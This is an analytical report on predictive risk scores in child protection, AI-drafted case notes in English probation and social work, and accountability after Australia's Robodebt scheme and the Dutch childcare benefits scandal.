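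The benefit in the trial may also have been due to chance. The overall result barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance, and the paper's findings have changed as Grimon and Mills corrected it. An earlier draft reported that workers with the tool investigated slightly fewer high-scoring children, but the pattern disappeared once they removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow teams that did not use the tool. An earlier claim that gaps between groups of children had narrowed significantly depended on a software error.

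A second randomised trial makes it less likely that these tools have no effect. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where team supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who could see a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for children at lower risk. People later made fewer new reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

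The team supervisors in Northampton followed the score and the Colorado teams did not, but the two places used it for different purposes. The Colorado teams had to decide whether a report met a legal standard, which the score did not measure. The score is much closer to what a team supervisor needs when deciding where to direct limited attention.

Fewer new reports in Northampton might mean safer children, but children in foster care are also away from the homes that neighbours and teachers were reporting. Grimon and Mills consider new reports a noisy measure. In their trial, new reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6 percent, and both changes could be due to chance. If the Northampton score also predicts removal, removing children because they score high would make the prediction come true.

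### Allegheny's screeners and the racial gap

The fault that gave Allegheny's screeners wrong scores for more than two years created a natural test of whether they obeyed the tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) summarises the research, which found that screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the launch, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could read the caller's allegations and the family's records, so a wrong score probably looked out of place. This is good evidence that screeners did not defer blindly to the tool, although they still followed some wrong scores.

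Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared screeners' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. They found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percent under the algorithm, and that workers reduced it to 9 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. That fairly describes the county's practice, but the comparison is still useful to anyone who wants to limit overrides, because it suggests that they prevent a wider racial gap.

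Rittenhouse and colleagues ask instead whether the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children. They used reports from 2010 to 2020 and calculated what score each family reported before the tool's launch would have had. In that period, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and six points more likely when the children had the same score. After the launch, the overall gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half.

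The method assumes that the gap would otherwise have continued its earlier trend. The researchers checked the result on removals using reports of abuse that state law requires the county to investigate, which the tool could not affect, and got similar results. Most of the change came in high-risk cases, where the software's default is to investigate. The default therefore probably caused some of the change, perhaps by leading screeners to investigate white families they would not have investigated before. Screeners also differed less from one another after the launch.

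Two of the three authors helped build the tool, and the earlier research on the wrong scores found no change in racial gaps after the launch. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but none of these studies suggests that screeners treated Black families worse after they began using the tool.

It is harder to tell whether Allegheny's decisions became more accurate. The county's own evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a closure as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. But the agency itself decides whether to take further action, and a child can suffer for two months without anyone reporting it. Grimon and Mills describe the results for children's welfare as less clear than those for racial gaps. Rittenhouse and colleagues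 report fewer errors for both Black and white children, but they define errors by whether children were later removed from their homes, which caseworkers and judges decide.

### Should a high score force an investigation?

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume that high-risk reports need investigation unless the team gives reasons for closing them. They argue that investigating by score would have predicted removals better than the teams' choices did. But a decision to investigate is not a prediction that the child will end up in foster care, and this test counts a visit as a mistake if it leads to help that keeps the family together. Haim and Vaithianathan also accept that a tool without access to the allegation lacks a legal basis for the decision.

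Grimon and Mills tested the same idea on their own data. They ranked the children in the group without the tool by score and simulated an algorithm that investigated the top 30 percent, the same share as the workers investigated. Where the algorithm and the workers made the same choice, they used the real outcome. Where only the workers investigated, they assumed that the child would have been just as safe without an investigation, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Even so, the algorithm roughly matched workers who had the tool only when Grimon and Mills assumed implausibly large benefits.

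A milder rule would require an investigation only at the top scores. Among children who scored 20, those whom workers didn't investigate later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more worrying hospital visits than average when workers lacked the tool, but only 0.1 more when they had it. So a compulsory rule might have protected children when workers had no score, but workers who had one were already investigating most of the children it would have protected.

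These results look surprisingly favourable to caseworkers, given that nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. This is partly because the weaker judges relied on facts that barely predict misconduct, such as an out-of-state address, while the caseworkers' extra information was the report itself, which the law asks them to judge. Caseworkers also work in teams, so a colleague can challenge a bad reason before a decision is made, while a judge usually decides alone. In the Colorado trial, larger teams narrowed some gaps between groups of children more than smaller teams did, although team size was not randomly assigned.

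The comparison is not exact because the bail study measured how well each judge chose whom to release, while the Colorado trial measured what happened when teams got a score. It is possible that many caseworkers are poor at overriding a score and that their colleagues correct them.

Caseworkers fear being blamed if a child dies after they close a report, much as judges fear being blamed if a defendant they release commits a crime. The Douglas scores changed two decisions, both toward intervention. In another meeting there, caseworkers worried that a report's score would lead a team supervisor to overturn their decision to close it. Requiring reasons for closing high-scoring reports, but not for investigating low-scoring ones, would add to the pressure to investigate.

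### Who gains and who loses from caseworkers' discretion

Caseworkers' discretion most obviously protects parents with long records. A tool built on past contact gives them high scores whatever the new report alleges, but the team can still close a trivial report. Discretion also protects children the agency has never heard of, because the tool has almost no data on them. One Douglas caseworker said the team would investigate a child's injury whatever the score, and guessed that the score would have been a 1 without the family's record.

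In the Colorado trial, an algorithm deciding alone would also have selected more Hispanic and low-income families for investigation than workers did, with no sign that this would have made their children safer.

The same trial suggests the opposite for Black families. Without the score, the investigation rate was 60 percentage points higher for low-risk Black children than for other low-risk children. With the score, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but its direction agrees with what Rittenhouse and colleagues found in Allegheny, where more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Discretion seems to have harmed Black families when screeners had no score, but helped them compared with using the score alone.

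Results over a wider area are less encouraging. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, counties with predictive tools showed no clear fall in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. These tools guided investigations already under way, so the results may not apply to call screening.

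A family's chance of benefiting from discretion also depends on whom the caseworkers believe. Douglas teams trusted doctors and police officers, and often doubted young children and adults in the middle of a divorce. Those doubts were surely right sometimes, but a frightened six-year-old has no way to answer them. Parents cannot correct a mistaken account either, because they take no part in the meeting. When a team closes a report, the family often never learns about it.

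None of the trials measured the harm an investigation does to parents, who may find it frightening and humiliating even when it ends well. In the Colorado trial, children benefited without a rise in the number of investigations. In Northampton, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care, which may have protected some of them but will have been a grave loss to some of their parents.

All the tools in these studies are statistical models of past records, and the value of caseworkers' discretion depends heavily on what those records leave out. An AI model that read the caller's account would remove caseworkers' best reason for disagreeing with it. Its predictions might be better, but caseworkers would have less to add, and a team that opened the model's assessment might find that the model had already interpreted the allegation for them.

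## What changes when AI writes the official's record?

Probation officers in England and Wales already use AI to draft notes of their meetings. The AI interprets what people tell the officers, and its notes go into the official record that later officials rely on.

### From the meeting to the file

The steps are much the same in probation and social work. The official records the conversation on a phone or laptop. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, condenses the transcript into a summary under preset headings. Many tools keep the transcript only temporarily (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*). The official should then read the summary, correct it and copy it into the case file.

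In an invented example, a man has left prison on licence, under conditions that include a ban on alcohol. He tells his probation officer that he nearly had a drink on Saturday but rang his brother instead. A lorry passes while he is talking, and the AI summary reads: "Reported drinking on Saturday. Brother is supportive." The officer has had nine other meetings that day, finds the note plausible and saves it. Three months later, a colleague considering whether to recall the man to prison for breaking his conditions finds what looks like an admitted breach, in a note the man has never seen.

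Many decisions depend on such files. A parole board reads a dossier about the prisoner. Bradley Read discusses in the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026) how these dossiers can shape a prisoner's identity and diminish their agency. A family court may use a social worker's notes to decide whether a child should go into care. Courts are piloting an AI tool that drafts notes of the interviews used for pre-sentence reports, which judges read before sentencing.

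The probation service's case system also has an AI search function that finds notes with a similar meaning even when the wording differs. An officer who has never met the man could therefore find "drinking on Saturday" in his file years later. A wrong sentence in a file can affect every later decision, whereas a wrong risk score usually affects only the decision at hand.

### What the hours measure

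The probation tool is called Justice Transcribe. The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service piloted it in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026. By mid-September more than 12,000 officers had it, and it had summarised over 1.5 million meetings, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of Justice Transcribe, in October 2026. It estimated that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Staff also told the auditors that they wrote better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervise.

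The Ministry of Justice (2026) published the same figure for hours saved in a June data release, labelling it a forecast based on assumptions about how many officers use the tool, how often, and how much time each meeting saves. Its next release, *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), uses a similar calculation, multiplying 1.2 million meetings by an assumed saving of about ten minutes each to get 200,000 hours.

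Officers summarised roughly 400,000 meetings in the eight weeks to the end of July. At that pace, saving ten minutes a meeting would free about 430,000 hours a year, which makes the forecast believable. But the forecast depends on the ten-minute figure, which the Ministry calls a broad operational assumption. If the forecast is right, each of the 12,000 officers gains about three quarters of an hour a week.

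The Ministry also warns that its calculation does not account for the quality of the summaries. An officer who saves a wrong summary without reading it gains more time than one who stops to correct it, so the hours saved do not measure accuracy. The August release gives no error rate. The hours also do not measure whether anyone on probation got more help, or whether more or fewer people went back to prison.

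In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, written for the probation inspectorate, the academics McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) are wary of the time savings because checking the drafts may add work. They also question whether an officer who no longer takes notes will build a better relationship with the person on probation, because taking notes by hand may be part of paying attention. Meers and colleagues similarly describe writing as part of how social workers reach a professional judgment. If so, handing the writing to software also removes some of the thinking behind that judgment.

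### What AI does in early release

The probation service needs the time because more people are leaving prison early. On 1 October 2026 the government began releasing eligible prisoners in England and Wales after a third of their sentence, instead of 40 or 50 percent, to stop prisons from filling up. About 700 left on the first day, and 4,500 are expected to have left by June 2027, according to Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026).

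Two weeks later, The National ran the headline *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026), but there is no good evidence that AI was choosing whom to free. The scheme ties release to a fixed share of the sentence, so it does not need a prediction about each prisoner, and the Ministry's selection of AI case studies includes no tool that picks people for release. That selection is not a full list, so AI may still help with something like the paperwork.

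The AI that the Ministry does describe is mostly used after release. Besides Justice Transcribe, it includes online check-ins, in which software compares a video of the person with a photo on file, and a system that matches the locations of tagged people with recorded crimes. An officer or analyst reviews the matches from both.

The notes may matter more under the new scheme than before. Pia Sinha, who runs the charity Prison Reform Trust, warned that the government's new licence conditions could sharply increase the number of recalled prisoners, which is already at a record high (Hewson (2026), in *PRT comment*). Each added condition is also one more that a faulty note can wrongly record as broken.

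### The errors that social workers found

Social work has better evidence on errors than probation does. By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, which interviewed 39 people for a study published that February. Most were social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools, and the rest were senior council managers and technical experts. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the study at a webinar whose transcript is CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

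Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some said the tools halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several said they could work normal hours for the first time in years. One used the time saved to message children about everyday things, such as how school had gone, in addition to the contact the law requires.

The same interviews uncovered serious mistakes, including a summary that wrongly recorded that a person had expressed thoughts of suicide. The legal charity JUSTICE says such errors can arise when the audio is poor or contains a long silence and the language model fills the gap by inferring what was said. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE calls this a hallucination risk that some developers have built in "as a design choice", because it also makes the text read better (Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription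 tools"*).

Meers and colleagues also review research on similar tools in medicine, which found that the tools sometimes left information out and recognised some accents, dialects and speech disorders less well. Someone with a strong accent, or whose speech has been affected by a stroke, may therefore get a worse record of the same meeting than another person would.

Thirty-nine interviews can show that these errors happen but not how often. Handwritten notes contain errors too, and a tired social worker writing up a visit two days later may well do worse than the software. Councils could find out which kind of note has more errors by checking samples of both against the audio, but the Ada Lovelace Institute calls current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

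### How carefully do staff check?

The study found that social workers accept full responsibility for the notes but differ widely on how reliable the tools are and what a human check should involve. An excerpt from the study in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* describes the tools as a new way for official records to misrepresent people's experiences. The institute, a professional body, sees many parallels with probation.

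Dumfries and Galloway, a rural council in Scotland, has stricter rules than the study suggests is typical. Its social work director, Stephen Morgan, told the webinar that staff must edit every note before they copy it into the case system, and that they are responsible for its contents. The council trained 1,100 staff but did not make them use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. Morgan compares it to a Dictaphone with a typist built in and says it does not analyse anything.

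The comparison with a typist is too generous, because the tool does more than type what is on the tape. It summarises the meeting and lists the agreed actions, which involves selecting what was important. The council also asks team supervisors to check that the notes are personal to the family and do not look as if AI wrote them. That check catches generic phrasing, but it will probably miss a fluent, specific sentence that is false, because the supervisor was not at the meeting.

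### Overriding a sentence

An official who overrides a risk score knows what the tool advised, and the agency can count the overrides. A draft note contains no recommendation to reject, so the official has to notice that a phrase is wrong, usually by comparing it with their own memory. Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen prompts the official to look for a missing remark. An officer in an early probation pilot told the Ministry of Justice about finishing the notes for ten appointments the same day and leaving at 8pm, which the officer considered a great improvement on spending the next morning catching up. It also meant checking ten summaries from memory at the end of a very long day.

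Evidence that officials resist scores therefore offers little reassurance about AI-written notes. Judges and caseworkers set a score aside when they thought they knew something it left out. An AI summary of an official's own meeting looks like what the official already knows, so it gives them much less reason to be suspicious. Nobody has shown that automation bias is worse with notes than with scores, but the usual protection against it, the official's own competing view of the case, is weaker.

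Corrections are also harder to monitor. An agency that keeps both the draft and the final note can count the changes, but a small number could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. Someone has to listen to the recording to tell which.

Officials cannot use their own memory to check an AI summary of other people's evidence. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service decides whom to ban from working with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, reports that the service now attaches an AI summary to every referral, about 1,200 a month, and has published no accuracy figure for the summaries. The service's caseworkers did not witness the events, so they can find a mistake in a summary only by reading the evidence it is meant to shorten.

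### Police statements

Police forces in England and Wales are beginning to use language models for evidence as well. Calder (2026), who studies the risks these models pose to criminal cases, lists statement generation among the tasks that forces are already trying or could take up within five years.

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that when Hertfordshire's police force tried using language models to write witness statements, the officers taking the statements had less to write. The force's disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service had more to do, because they had to disclose every version of a statement that an officer had produced with the tool. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues present this extra work as a hidden burden. The disclosure also protects defendants, because a defence lawyer can see which words came from the software and which the officer changed.

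Criminal cases have a further protection. According to Lefley, the police and prosecutors have a joint procedure that stresses the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it. But some of the tools social workers use delete the audio within 30 days by default. A parent who tells a family court "I didn't say that" may then be unable to prove it, and the court unable to check. Deletion could also help a dishonest parent dispute an accurate note.

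### What the person knows and can refuse

Dumfries and Galloway gives families leaflets about the tool, and Morgan reports that very few have expressed serious concern. The Ministry of Justice's description of Justice Transcribe does not cover whether someone on probation can refuse to be recorded. Even with a right to refuse, someone who can be sent back to prison may not feel free to use it. The ministry's official transparency record for the tool was still in progress after the tool had been used in 1.5 million meetings.

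Meers and colleagues ran an experiment to test how 1,102 carers in England would feel about the tools. Each carer read one of three randomly assigned versions of a story about Alex, who has a chronic illness and becomes tearful during a social worker's assessment. The social worker either typed notes, used an AI summary and corrected it, or used an AI summary without checking it. The table gives the percentage of carers who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

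| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| It was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| It treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| It respected Alex's privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |
| It gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |

The carers thought a checked AI summary was about as good a basis for a fair decision as typed notes. They still rated it much lower on privacy and on treating Alex as a person, so careful checking does not remove every objection. These were members of a paid survey panel reacting to a story, and people who have lived through such a meeting might feel differently. The carers were also told that the social worker had checked the summary properly, which a real family cannot know.

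Connected by Data's *AI and trust in relational public services* (2026) notes that organisations have no general norm or duty to declare when they use AI to communicate with someone. Two UK government departments issued guidance on AI in social care in November 2026, which the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *AI in social care* (2026) describes as a foundation for safe adoption. By then, dozens of councils had been using the tools for months. A later section covers the legal rights to notice and explanation.

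### More time against unnoticed errors

The benefit is shared among many people and is small for each person. An officer who saves three quarters of an hour a week can listen a little longer to everyone, as long as managers do not fill the time with other work. Morgan said some other areas had treated the time saved as an opportunity to give social workers more cases. Families there may get no extra attention, although more of them may get a social worker.

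The harm falls heavily on a few people. Suppose, hypothetically, that one summary in a thousand contained an unnoticed error serious enough to affect a later decision. That rate would be very low for most purposes, but over 1.5 million meetings it would leave 1,500 people with a damaging error on file, and most of them would not know.

This is not a good reason to go back to handwriting. When a person and an official disagreed about a handwritten note, the file contained only the official's version. A recording could settle the disagreement, and it might give adults who grew up in care a fuller account of their childhood when they ask for their files. But these benefits depend on the agency keeping the audio for as long as someone might rely on the note. The drawback is that the agency would be storing hours of families' most painful conversations. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers and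 people who have been through care proceedings to help set the rules.

A simpler safeguard is to let the person read the summary before the meeting ends, while they and the official still remember what was said. It would not work for a young child, and some people would be afraid to object. It would also take some of the ten minutes.

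## Who answers when a tool produces wrongful decisions?

A wrong note or score usually harms one person, but a fault in a tool's design can lead an agency to repeat the same wrong decision across hundreds of thousands of cases. Australia's government did this with benefit debts between 2015 and 2019. In the same decade, the Dutch tax authority treated thousands of innocent parents as fraudsters with the help of a risk score. Both governments eventually apologised and paid compensation, but that doesn't settle whether anyone answered for what happened.

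The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an official or an agency, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Goldsmith and Yang's summary of the idea omits the consequences, but the two benefit scandals show why they belong in the definition. Several forums questioned the agencies, and some ruled against them, but the agencies carried on as before.

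Compensating victims is separate from holding officials accountable. A state can pay victims without requiring any official to explain anything, and it can punish an official without compensating the victims.

### How Robodebt made debts out of averages

"Robodebt" is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only employers' reports, which often gave a single total for the year. The scheme's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

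Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her $500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while claiming. To see what this costs her, suppose also that the full benefit is $600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (these rates are invented).

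| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $1,000 | $0 |
| What the software assigned | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit the software calculated | $0 | $400 |

The software calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or $2,600 in total. The government adds a 10 percent penalty and bills her $2,860 that she does not owe.

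If the employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the software would have put the $13,000 into those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to report dates more precisely than by financial year. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, who are less likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

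For years before Robodebt, officials had matched tax data with benefit records and used the mismatches to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, the government set out to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year. It could afford this only by taking the officer out of most cases.

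### How the legal warning disappeared

The inquiry, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, traces the scheme to staff at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits. They proposed it in late 2014 to a government that wanted savings. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister soon afterwards, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

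A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefit policy and law. Its lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015 a briefing for ministers repeated that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work together on the plan and the necessary legal changes.

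On 25 March the cabinet's budget committee approved the scheme. The proposal before it did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains part of what happened in those five weeks. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two officials at Social Services that the revised plan would not involve averaging, and he deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal. Both officials realised before the committee met that the plan still included it. By then they had accepted Human Services' argument that averaging was no different in principle from what compliance officers had always done.

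Frontline staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in early 2017 that the new process skipped checks that would have shown many debts to be wrong. The managers did not stop the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff when the agency designs new programmes.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that he allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why new legislation was no longer considered necessary. The anti-corruption investigators accepted his evidence that he had noticed no significant inconsistency. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Its members relied mainly on summaries by the Department of Finance, and treated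 a department head's signature on a proposal as a guarantee that the department had dealt with every issue.

That is a reasonable defence against a charge of dishonesty, but a disturbing account of how a government adopts a tool. The ministers relied on the departments, and one department relied on the other's assurances, though the other wanted the scheme. The investigators think officials at Finance must have understood that the savings depended on averaging, yet nobody there asked whether it was legal. They also concluded that competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme, at least until parliament changed the law.

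### The recipient has to prove the software wrong

Before Robodebt, an officer had to find evidence of a debt. The department then began treating the mismatch as evidence and raised a debt against any recipient who did not disprove it.

Many people could not prove their earnings. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. The department sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

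Only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, and replying could also lead to a debt. Some recipients confirmed the annual total on the screen because it was correct, and the software then averaged it and raised a debt against them. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those it had dealt with. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. The department could then deduct money from current benefits, seize tax refunds or send in debt collectors.

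Some people who received these letters did owe money, because irregular earnings are hard to report accurately. Even they could not find out how much they owed or why.

### Four chances to stop the scheme

By January 2017 newspapers were full of wrong debts, and several bodies outside the department had the power to question it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry that month. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, misled the investigators about why the department had dropped its legal objection. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers used the report to answer critics.

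Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because an average cannot prove what a person earned in a particular fortnight. Human Services disagreed with these rulings but did not appeal. It recalculated the winners' debts and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument worked.

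In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never had it finalised and did not act on it.

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services reduced Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt. The government settled Amato's case, the court declared the debt invalid, and in November the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on that basis.

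Only the Federal Court cases ended averaging for everyone. The Ombudsman had found in the scheme's favour, Human Services had applied each tribunal ruling only to the person who won it, and Social Services had not acted on the law firm's opinion. A tool makes it easy to limit a ruling to one person's case. A supervisor might start to doubt a caseworker who lost a string of appeals, but Human Services could lose appeal after appeal and keep using the same calculation.

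### What Robodebt cost, and whom

The Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that the government was bound to lose part of a class action brought by recipients. The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in parliament in June 2020. A settlement in 2021 added about $112 million.

The Royal Commission later revealed that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations, and the recipients' lawyers used this to reopen the settlement. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, so the average is about $3,800 each. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and, in mid-2028, to start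 paying people who chose an individual assessment. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 may therefore wait twelve years for the last of the money. Eligible people who missed the May 2026 registration deadline will get nothing from the new settlement.

Money cannot repair the worst harm. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick each lost a son to suicide after the department had sent him a debt notice. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that the judge thanked both mothers and criticised officials who were insulated from the consequences of their actions. The article puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion.

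Taxpayers bore that cost. Morrison's government announced the refunds and debt cancellations in 2020, and a government of the other main party agreed to the later $475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, that government's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government". Morrison's government had lost the 2022 election, though voters had many other reasons to reject it.

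Individual officials faced consequences late, if at all. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees officials' conduct, reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code 97 times in total. They included two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Those still in the service received reprimands, fines or demotions, which could not be imposed on those who had left.

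The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate. Its inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an investigation began in April 2025. In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson, who had both already retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

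An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions learns more about how a scheme came about, but a criminal court may be unable to use their answers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In Australia the software replaced the official. In the Netherlands an official handled the case, and the result was no better.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their own estimates, and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on past cases, to predict which applications contained errors or fraud. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and that officials got no explanation of why it had flagged a file.

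Once a parent was under suspicion, officials often stopped the allowance and demanded years of paperwork. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. In a hypothetical case, a mother who received €10,000 and owed the childminder €1,500, but had receipts for only €1,400, had to repay the full €10,000, although a proportionate decision would have cost her a small sum. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and these parents lost access to the normal repayment plan.

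The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The parents therefore had a court that could have imposed consequences, but for years it sided with the agency.

The model was only part of the problem. Many of the worst cases came from a fraud team that suspected particular childminding agencies and treated all of their customers as suspects. Officials and judges had chosen the all-or-nothing reading of the law without any algorithm. The model added a steady supply of suspects, selected partly by nationality, to a process that could ruin them over a missing receipt. A fairer model would only have spread that harm more evenly, whereas a proportionate rule would have made being flagged much less dangerous.

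As in Australia, an insider had raised the alarm. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman, who unlike the Australian Ombudsman had not been misled, published a critical report on 232 of these families in August 2017, but most of the parents still waited years for help.

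*Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry, criticised the tax authority, the government, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the harsh law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

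A cabinet's resignation is the heaviest political penalty available, and here it fell on the level of government that was in charge. But an election was due two months later anyway, and Mark Rutte, who had been prime minister throughout the affair, won it and formed the next government. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister from 2012 to 2017, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party, so he may have lost more than Rutte did.

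### Why it is hard to find the responsible person

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In Robodebt, one person came up with the data match, another wrote the proposal, another removed a word from it, several signed it and others built the software. Each could truthfully say that the scheme would not have existed without the others.

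Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility. It can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below, hold every member responsible, or judge each individual by what that person did. Australia's refunds and settlements held the organisation responsible, which got money to the victims but penalised no official. The Dutch ministers' resignation was a collective penalty, and some of them had not been in office when the tax authority adopted the model.

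Judging individuals is the fairest method but also the slowest. The Australian investigators held private hearings on 35 days with 39 people to decide what six of them had known at three moments. They could not question Malisa Golightly, a deputy head of Human Services who had run the scheme under intense pressure and had died before the Royal Commission began. The department had paid the consultancy PwC to review the scheme but never took delivery of its final report, and the investigators concluded that this was probably Golightly's decision. They may well be right, but she could not answer for it, and that is the first thing Bovens's definition requires.

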